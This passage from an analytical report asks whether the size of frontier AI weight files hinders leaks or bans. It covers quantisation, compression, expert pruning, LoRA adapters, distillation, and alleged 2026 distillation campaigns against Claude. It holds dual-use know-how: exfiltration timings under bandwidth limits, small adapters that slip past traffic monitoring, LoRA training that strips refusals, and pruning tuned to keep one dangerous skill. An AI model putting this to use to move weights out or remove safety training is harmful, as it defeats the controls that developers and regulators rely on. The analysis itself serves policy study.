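The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, said that no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. Numbat would be one if it were genuine. Another reported "leak" of 2026 seems to have involved access to a running model. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people outside the intended group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had offered to about 40 organisations. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, considered this almost inevitable because thousands of people at those organisations probably had access. Someone who uses a running model never receives its weights, so the size of the weight file doesn't protect against this kind of access.

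Nobody has confirmed a public leak of a closed model's terabyte-sized file, but this is weak evidence that size prevents such leaks. Suppose developers had kept 20 closed models of that size, each with a 10% chance of leaking. The chance of seeing no leaks would be 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, so the risk could be serious even if none had leaked. Developers also guard their largest models more closely and give the weights to fewer outsiders than Meta or Mistral did, which could explain the absence of leaks even if size made no difference.

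Covert copying is the least likely kind to become known. LLaMA and miqu are well documented because the leakers wanted strangers to have them and posted links in public. A foreign intelligence service that stole a frontier model would want to run it secretly, and friends who passed a drive around would have no reason to announce it. Failed attempts may stay secret too, since a company that catches an employee copying weights can dismiss them without telling anyone. The known cases therefore provide some evidence about public distribution, where both leaks succeeded within days, but almost none about private transfers of the largest files.

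## Shrinking the file, or sending only the changes

A distributor could shrink Kimi K3's 1.56 TB file before sending it. According to premise 4 of the size argument, nobody can shrink it much without losing the ability that made the model worth banning. How far that is true depends on how much room for compression the developer left in the file, and developers now leave much less than they did in early 2025. A recipient who already has a closely related model may need only the differences between the two.

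### Rounding a block of numbers

Quantisation replaces each parameter with a nearby value from a short list, so the file only has to record the value's place in the list. A 4-bit code can tell 16 values apart. A simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, together with a scale that a block of parameters shares. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and retraining models, describes a common 4-bit format that restores each parameter in this way, with 32 parameters to a block:

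parameter = whole number × block scale

The table shows the steps for a block of only eight numbers. The largest, ignoring signs, is 0.70, and dividing it by 7 gives a scale of 0.10. The software divides each number by the scale and stores the result rounded to the nearest whole number. To run the model, it multiplies the stored numbers by 0.10.

| Original | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 2 bits | Restored |
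|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.34 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.21 | −2 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.58 | −6 | −0.60 | −1 | −0.70 |
| 0.43 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 |

At 4 bits, the largest error is 0.04. At 2 bits, the same scheme allows only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the scale rises to 0.70 and five of the eight numbers become zero.

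A single large number can make the rest of its block much less accurate. If the 0.70 had been 7.00, the 4-bit scale would have been 1.0, and every other number except −0.58 would have been rounded to zero. Smaller blocks limit this damage, but each block needs its own scale, which is why K3's format, MXFP4, takes 4.25 bits per number instead of 4. MXFP4 spaces its 16 values more closely near zero, where most parameters lie, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

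### Ability lost at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, measured how much performance full-sized mixture-of-experts models lose when they are shrunk. They took three 671-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had published at 8 bits and ran several smaller versions through nine tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. The table shows the weighted average score out of 100 and the file size in decimal gigabytes, calculated from the average number of bits. The paper lists the 4-bit file as 377 instead of 404 because it uses binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.

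| Version | Average bits | File size | R1 | V3 | V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 | 671 GB | 85.8 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| 4-bit | 4.8 | 404 GB | 85.2 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| 3-bit | 3.8 | 320 GB | 84.3 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| 3-bit, mixed | 3.6 | 301 GB | 85.5 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| 2-bit | 2.9 | 244 GB | not tested | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| 2-bit, Unsloth | 2.7 | 227 GB | 85.0 | not tested | not tested |

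Going from 8 bits to 4 changed scores by less than a point, and V3's rose slightly, probably by chance. Zhao and colleagues' mixed 3-bit version did better than the ordinary 3-bit version despite being smaller, because it keeps the most sensitive layers at 4 or 6 bits.

The ordinary 2-bit version did much worse, especially on hard problems. V3's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, fell from 38 to 15. R1 lost less than a point with Unsloth's 2-bit version, which also gives some weights more bits than others. Part of that difference may come from the models, since R1 reasons at length before answering and V3 doesn't.

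Because DeepSeek published these models at 8 bits, the comparison can't show how much performance a model loses going from 16 bits to 8. Zhao and colleagues found almost no loss on a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 79.9 at 16 bits and 79.7 at 8. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, arguing that standard tests can miss differences that users notice. They cite human ratings of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B on programming, where the 16-bit version got 1293 and the 8-bit version 1277. A gap that small would hardly make a dangerous model safe.

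Better methods have since made very low precision more usable, so a quantised model's precision alone is a poor guide to what it can still do. *ProQuant* (2026) compares several ways of storing the experts of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at an average of about 2.5 bits. The 16-bit original solved 95% of a set of 500 mathematics problems. Versions made with two earlier methods solved 52% and 40%, and the version made with the new method solved 93%. With the new method, the model's average over six tests fell from 80.9 to 78.5, and the largest loss was in tool use, which requires calling other programs correctly. At 1.5 bits, the average was 67.3.

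### Savings that developers have already taken

The familiar claim that quantisation cuts a file to a quarter of its size assumes that the original has 16 bits per parameter. Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 already had only about 8 when it was released in July 2025. Willison (2025) recorded its size as 958.52 GB in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* and, four months later, as 1.03 TB in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, which is the same amount if the earlier figure was in binary gigabytes. The newer K2 Thinking also had a trillion parameters, but Moonshot had trained it for 4-bit storage and its file was only 594 GB. Moonshot also trained K3 for 4-bit storage.

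This leaves less room for anyone else to shrink the files. The table compares the published sizes of Moonshot's models with the sizes of Unsloth's versions, using Unsloth's figures from *Kimi K2*, *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Published size | Unsloth's version | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.09 TB | 245 GB | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 610 GB | 350 GB | 43% |
| Kimi K3, 2-bit version | 1.56 TB | 861 GB | 45% |
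| Kimi K3, smallest version | 1.56 TB | 594 GB | 62% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is equally hard to shrink because it already averages 4.33 bits per parameter, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF*, a Hugging Face page offering smaller versions. One ordinary 4-bit conversion saves only 3%, and another makes the file about a tenth larger. Converting the model to 8 bits would nearly double its size without restoring the precision lost in the original rounding.

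Shrinking K3 to a quarter of its size would mean storing it in 390 GB, or about 1.1 bits per parameter. Even at 1 bit per parameter, it would take up 350 GB, far more than the leaked Mistral model's roughly 35 GB.

### Kimi K3 below 4 bits

Unsloth measured its versions of K3 in two ways. The first is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text; lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The second is how often the small version's most likely next token matches the full model's.

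| File size | Average bits | Same next token | Perplexity | Time to send at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 100% | 1.46 | 7.2 days |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 1.74 | 4.0 days |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.13 | 3.3 days |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 2.36 | 3.0 days |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 2.58 | 2.8 days |

A different token is not necessarily a mistake, since "big" may do as well as "large", but a long task gives the compressed version many chances to make one. Unsloth found that 1-bit versions of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B still answer short factual questions but tend to repeat themselves endlessly and fail to call tools. Unsloth advises against using them for agentic work.

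That advice doesn't hold for every model. In November 2026, Unsloth reported that a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made with a newer method, scored 65.8% on DeepSWE, a programming test that requires this sort of work. K3 scored 67.5% at full precision. The two results may come from different test set-ups, but they leave little doubt that a heavily quantised model can still program well.

A careless conversion can ruin a model even when it saves less space. Unsloth, which has an interest in making its own versions look good, reports that another user's 619 GB version of K3 had a perplexity of 54.6. But an independent test supports Unsloth's main claim. qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a Hugging Face page by a user who also makes small versions, reports a perplexity of 1.88 for Unsloth's 594 GB file and 1.35 for the full model. These figures are lower than Unsloth's because qtum tested on a different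 text.

qtum also looked for the smallest version that would still work. With the experts at about 1.56 bits per parameter and most other parts at 4 or 5, the file came to 580 GB. A format with 1.125 bits per parameter brought it down to 501 GB, but the perplexity rose to about 500,000 and the model was useless. That format records only whether each parameter is positive or negative, along with one scale for every 128 of them. qtum concluded that 1.56 bits is the practical minimum for the experts with llama.cpp, the widely used free program that made these files. Developers can train models from the start to work with such crude formats, but a distributor has to take K3 as it is.

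Premise 4 is therefore partly true for K3. Quantisation can remove nearly half the file with a moderate loss of quality and about 60% with a larger loss, but not 90%. Even the smaller reduction helps a distributor somewhat, because the 861 GB version fits on a 1 TB drive. The 594 GB version is smaller than the average US cable customer's monthly traffic, but about ten times what that customer uploads in a month.

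A thief inside a guarded laboratory would gain more from a smaller file. If outgoing traffic were limited to 10 Mbit/s, as in the smuggling example, sending K3 would take 14 days at full size and five and a half days at 594 GB. But the thief would first have to make the smaller version without attracting attention. qtum spent about 11 hours measuring which parameters matter most and another 2 hours and 40 minutes converting the file, on a server with eight H100 chips and 2 TB of memory. Outside the laboratory, one person can do this work and share the result with everyone else.

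### Packing the same numbers more tightly

Quantisation changes the parameters. Lossless compression, which is what a ZIP program does, makes a file smaller in such a way that the recipient can restore it exactly. It works by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. Suppose that a file contains four symbols, which make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the total. Fixed codes would need 2 bits per symbol. With the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average is:

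½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

In this example, 1.75 bits is also the entropy, which is the lowest average that any lossless code for individual symbols can reach. The entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all symbols, where p is each symbol's share. When every symbol is equally common, the entropy equals the length of the fixed codes and compression saves nothing.

The usual 16-bit format for parameters leaves a lot to save. It uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent, which gives the number's rough magnitude as a power of two, and 7 for the digits that follow. A trained model's parameters are mostly small and of similar magnitude, so a few exponents occur again and again. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examines, the three most common exponents cover more than 67% of the parameters and the seven most common cover over 95%. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 40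 of the 256 possible exponents occur at all, and put the entropy of the exponent at about 2.6 bits. The sign and the digits look almost random. The total is then:

1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits instead of 16

DFloat11, a format from Zhang and colleagues, comes close to this limit and saves about 30%. It cuts Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB, and the model's outputs stay bit-for-bit identical.

At 8 bits per parameter, the exponent has only about 4 bits, so there is less to remove. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*, cut the file sizes of five language models by 9.8% to 14.8%. The largest saving was on DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose file shrank by about 100 GB.

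In a 4-bit format like K3's, the shared scale records the rough magnitude of the whole block, so the predictable part is no longer repeated for every number. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) also treats the predictable exponent as a feature of unquantised numbers. Heilper and Singer tried to compress 4-bit values in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025), but they found patterns close to random and saved nothing useful. The scales did compress, from 41 GB to 23 GB in a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, but this reduced the whole model by only about 5%.

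K3's dimensions allow a similar estimate. Its scales take up about 85 GB and the parts outside the experts 110 GB. If the scales compressed as well as DeepSeek's and the other parts shrank by 30%, the saving would be about 71 GB, or less than 5% of the file. Even if the scales took no space, the saving would be under 8%.

*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found more room for compression. It measured entropy in models from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and reported that up to tenfold compression is theoretically possible. That figure comes from plain 4-bit formats in which a few values account for most of the parameters. Such files compress well because rounding has already discarded much of the information, as in the 2-bit column of the worked example, where most entries are zero. For formats with a scale per group, which are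 more like K3's, the paper found files only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as the entropy limit. If the same held for K3's experts, they would shrink from 1.45 TB to between 1.1 and 1.3 TB, which would shorten a week's upload by only a day or two.

### Removing experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to save space, because some experts are rarely used. qtum counted how often K3's router picked each of the 896 experts in one layer while the model processed sample text. The router picked the most-used expert 57,948 times and the least-used 52 times.

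To remove an expert, the distributor deletes its parameters and its entry in the router, which then sends the words to other experts. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) removes the same number of experts from every layer, one layer at a time. It evaluates each layer using sample text that has passed through the layers already cut, so later choices account for the damage from earlier cuts.

Choosing which experts to remove is difficult because a rarely used expert may matter a great deal for the few words it handles. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) scores each expert by multiplying the weight the router gives it by the size of its output, then averaging over only the words for which the router picks it. An expert with rare but important uses therefore gets a high score.

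They tested the method on models including a 4-bit version of Kimi K2, without any further training afterwards. Scores are percentages.

| Test of Kimi K2 | All experts | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming tasks | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Tool use, all tasks | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Tool use over several turns | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
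| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

K2 programmed as well as before with half its experts removed, but its score on longer tool-use tasks fell by more than half. Its score on multiple-choice questions also fell, which fits the evidence that a model's facts are spread over all its experts. When Lasby and colleagues instead removed the half used least often, the score on short programming tasks dropped to 5.6% and the model failed to fix any software.

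The sample text largely determines which abilities survive. When Lasby and colleagues chose experts using general web text instead of programming examples, the models' programming scores fell sharply, in some cases to zero. This matters for a ban because a distributor who wanted one dangerous skill could choose sample text that exercises it and let the model's other abilities deteriorate. Premise 4 is therefore weaker for a narrow skill than for a model's general ability.

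qtum removed 64 of the 896 experts in each layer of the 580 GB version of K3, reducing it to 540 GB. Perplexity rose from 1.92 to 1.96, well within the margin of error, but the test text had only about 6,000 tokens, so the test could easily have missed the loss of a specialised skill.

Removing half of K3's experts would leave a file of about 0.84 TB at the original precision, or about 0.3 TB if the distributor also stored the remaining experts at 1.56 bits. The results for K2 make it plausible that the larger version would still be useful for programming. They give little reason to expect the same of the smaller one, because removing experts and lowering precision each use up some of the redundancy that the other depends on.

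### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers have also tried to measure how much information a model stores, which would set a lower limit on file size, whatever the format. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained small models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits of factual information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Rounding the trained models' parameters to 8 bits did not reduce how much they stored, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

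In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of bits, which have no pattern to learn and so can only be memorised. They measured how much better than chance the trained models predicted these strings, and estimated that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this figure only from 3.5 to 3.8.

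A file can't hold more information than its length in bits. If K3 stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, any file that preserved all of it would need at least 700 GB. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would need at least 1.26 TB. Moonshot's 1.56 TB is at most about twice the minimum by either estimate.

Unsloth's 594 GB version is below both figures and still works. Either K3 stores less than its parameters could hold, or the small version has lost information that a perplexity test on ordinary text doesn't reveal, and both are likely. Many facts appear in the training data far fewer than 1,000 times, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixture-of-experts models store somewhat less per parameter than dense ones. They also tested much smaller models than K3, so the 700 GB figure is only a rough guide.

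This minimum is for keeping everything the model knows. Someone who wants only its knowledge of one subject needs a fraction of that size, and might get that knowledge by training a smaller model on K3's outputs instead of cutting K3 down.

### Adapters: sending a small correction

All these methods produce a complete model, whereas an adapter contains only a change to a model that the recipient already has. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021.

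Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary retraining can change every number in a matrix W. With LoRA, the trainer leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has as many columns as the layer has inputs and as many rows as it has outputs, then B has one row per output and A has one column per input. They share a small inner dimension r, called the rank. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. A column (1, 2, 0) and a row (3, 0, 1), for example, produce this change to nine parameters from only six stored numbers:

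| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a multiple of the same pattern, (3, 0, 1). A higher rank allows more patterns and so more complicated changes. The number of parameters to store is:

r × (inputs + outputs)

Moonshot AI's K3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers as it passes between layers. A matrix with that many inputs and outputs has 7,168 × 7,168, or about 51.4 million, parameters. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 16 × (7,168 + 7,168), or 229,376, parameters, which is 0.45% as many. At 16 bits each, the adapter's parameters take up less than half a megabyte.

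The size of a full adapter depends on how many matrices it covers. An adapter for four such matrices in each of K3's 93 layers would be about 170 MB, which a 20 Mbit/s connection could send in just over a minute. Covering the experts would take much more space because K3 has over 82,000 of them, each with three matrices. Rank-1 adapters for all of these matrices would take 3.3 GB, and rank-16 adapters would take 53 GB. The rank-16 set would still be only 3% of the size of K3, and a sender could upload it in six hours over the same connection.

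### What an adapter can teach

An adapter this small can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) used adapters to remove nearly all of that model's refusals, with one GPU and for less than $200. The model already had the knowledge to answer, so the adapter only had to stop it from refusing.

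New knowledge is harder to fit into an adapter. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on large amounts of programming and mathematics data. The model learned less with adapters of ordinary rank than with full retraining, but it also lost less of its other abilities. The changes from full retraining had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter.

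Schulman and the company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that adapters match full retraining on datasets of the size developers typically use to teach a finished model new behaviour, provided the adapter covers all the layers. Adapters fall behind when the data contain more information than they can store. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and receives a score, even rank 1 was enough, because the score from each attempt gives the adapter very little information to store.

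In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 numbers. Each number takes 16 bits, so the change takes up only 26 bytes. That is too small to store much mathematics, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the base model already.

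The evidence suggests that an adapter works well for bringing out abilities that a base model already has in some form, but poorly for adding a large body of new facts. By the estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the 170 MB adapter could hold about 20 MB of knowledge. That is enough for a specialised manual but far less than the difference in knowledge between a weak model and a frontier one.

### When both people have the same base model

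The size argument fails for adapters when the base model is lawful and many people have it. The dangerous part could be sent as an email attachment without any internet provider noticing, and it would fit easily on any phone. A company that had secretly trained an adapter for an open-weight model also couldn't protect it by watching for large transfers, because the file would be much smaller than the weights of a frontier model trained from scratch.

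If the government has banned the base model, anyone without a copy still needs all 1.56 TB of K3 or one of the reduced versions. People who downloaded the base before the ban need only the adapter, which is one reason a ban on an open-weight model works better before release than after. Outsiders also don't have the base weights of Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed frontier models, so a thief who stole only the latest changes couldn't use them.

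Sometimes the developer has retrained every parameter, as Mistral may have done when it built the leaked model from Llama 2. A sender can still subtract the old model from the new one and compress the difference, but this saves much less. Heilper and Singer tried this on successive copies of a 6.7-billion-parameter model saved during its training, and the smallest compressed difference was 38% of the full 16-bit size. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, that would be 760 GB, more than a 4-bit copy of the whole model. A sender could instead approximate the difference with an adapter, but might lose some of what the model learned in retraining.

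A ban on the adapter alone would be very hard to enforce, because people could share copies as easily as photographs. Regulators would do better to test the base model before its release with adapters trained to bring out dangerous abilities, and use the results to decide whether to allow the base model at all.

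## Distillation into smaller models

Quantising a model or removing its experts requires someone to have the full original weights. With distillation, the distributor trains a smaller student model to imitate the larger teacher and shares only the student's file. If the teacher is a closed model, the distributor can pay for its answers and train the student on them without having the teacher's weights. Premise 5 of the size argument is that no smaller model has the ability that made the large one worth banning. Whether that is true depends on how much a student can learn through distillation.

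### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. At each position in the training text, the trainer calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

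loss = −Σ p × ln q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The chef added a pinch of".

| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | −p × ln q |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| pepper | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| gravel | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The loss is 0.95. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the student matched the teacher exactly, so training moves probability from "gravel" to the other two words. Ordinary training on a text that continues with "salt" would only make "salt" more likely, without teaching the student that "pepper" is a far better guess than "gravel".

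The formula often includes a temperature, which divides the models' raw scores before the trainer converts them to probabilities. A high temperature makes unlikely words count for more. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students with a temperature of 1, which leaves the formula above unchanged.

### Training on text that the teacher wrote

Matching the teacher's probabilities is easy for someone who has its weights, but customers of a closed model mostly receive text. They can still train a student to predict that text one token at a time, as they would with human-written text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that most people now use "distillation" to mean this, and that "synthetic data" would describe it better.

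The student no longer learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to the words it didn't choose. But if the teacher writes out its reasoning before each answer, the student can learn from the steps as well as the result.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek published the first widely copied demonstration of distillation in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained R1, the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the quantisation tests, and then trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples.

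About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, nearly all in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 generate several answers to each problem and kept only those that were correct and readable. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek used the examples to train existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

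The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming puzzles. The sizes are calculated for 4-bit copies, but DeepSeek did not test the students at that precision.

| Model | Size at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 336 GB | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
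| Llama, 70 billion | 35 GB | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 4 GB | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not disclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

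The 32-billion-parameter student has 5% of R1's parameters but reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% of its scores on the science and programming tests. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics, though it solved only half as many programming puzzles.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0 on AIME, while the distilled version scored 72.6 and took less compute to train.

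Researchers came to study these student models routinely. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used five of them to study how reasoning changes with model size.

All four tests use short, self-contained problems with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek warned that its examples were mostly single questions and answers, which might limit R1 in longer conversations. R1 itself fixed 49.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and correctly answered 30.1% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA, but DeepSeek reported neither score for the students.

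DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, and R1's training included the 800,000 examples. Comparing the two suggests how the students would have scored on factual tests. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, a mathematics test, against V3's 39.2. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, it scored only 30.1 against 24.9, and it did slightly worse than V3 on a Chinese version of that test. Training that doubled the mathematics score therefore made little difference to recall, even in a model large enough to store many facts.

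### The student's size and the teacher's strength

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured how a student's quality depends on its own size and on its teacher. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and recorded each one's average loss when predicting ordinary text. Lower is better. Their distillation scaling law has this general form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>)<sup>γ</sup>

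N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their experiments. The factor g grows as the teacher gets stronger relative to the student. The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

More training text brings the student closer to the teacher, but it cannot fully make up for missing parameters, because the term A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> remains however large D becomes.

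Busbridge and colleagues found that when the teacher became too strong, the student had more trouble imitating its predictions and eventually got worse. They call this the capacity gap. A distributor who wants a very small file might therefore do better with a moderately strong teacher than with the strongest one available.

With enough text and computing power, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient when a trained teacher already existed and the budget for the student was limited, which is roughly a distributor's situation.

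The law only roughly predicts what smaller models could learn from K3. K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments, and the student models learned by matching their teachers' probabilities instead of training on worked solutions.

### The training text fits on a memory stick

If each of 800,000 examples has 5,000 tokens and each token takes about 4 bytes as text, the whole collection takes up:

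800,000 × 5,000 × 4 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB

DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,355 tokens, which makes the whole collection about 17 GB. That is about 2% of the size of R1's published file and 1% of the size of K3's. A 20 Mbit/s connection can upload the collection in under two hours, and ZIP compression would make it smaller. The 32-billion-parameter student model takes up 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so a distributor could send either the examples or the trained model in about the same time.

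The teacher's probabilities take up far more room than its text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, each position in the text needs 200 kilobytes, so DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would need 860 TB. Storing only the ten most likely tokens at each position, at about 6 bytes each, would take 260 GB. Someone training a student to match the probabilities would usually do better to run both models side by side than to transfer the probabilities.

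A thief inside an AI company might not need to train a smaller model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A capable distilled model may therefore already be on the company's servers.

### What developers alleged in 2026

In that post, published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said all three targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

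In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much higher figures. Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, so the last column of the table assumes 5,000 tokens each to estimate how much text they contain. At 1,000 tokens each, the sizes would be a fifth as large.

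| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Text at 5,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 3.0 TB |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 460 GB |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 242 GB |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 68 GB |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 8 GB |

Alibaba's exchanges could have contained twice as much data as K3's weight file, but limits on outgoing traffic would not have stopped them, because Anthropic sells answers. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Those 860 exchanges contain about 17 MB of text, as much data as 8 to 20 seconds of 4K video. Anthropic instead looks for patterns, such as hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and send variations of the same prompt.

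Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the answers as training data. SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that resell access to Claude.

In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their AI development.

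### How the accused and outside researchers replied

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, ridiculed the claim about Fable in a post quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Xian wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers late in K3's training. Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days, because Fable had customers before Anthropic switched it off in June.

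Other experts quoted by Shen said that the government had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Chinese government insisted its AI companies had made their progress independently. Alibaba did not answer Chen and Zhang's request for comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back.

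Anthropic is best placed to count exchanges because it has the server records, but it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls on China. The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's September report also describes Moonshot's campaign as targeting its Opus models and does not mention Fable as a target.

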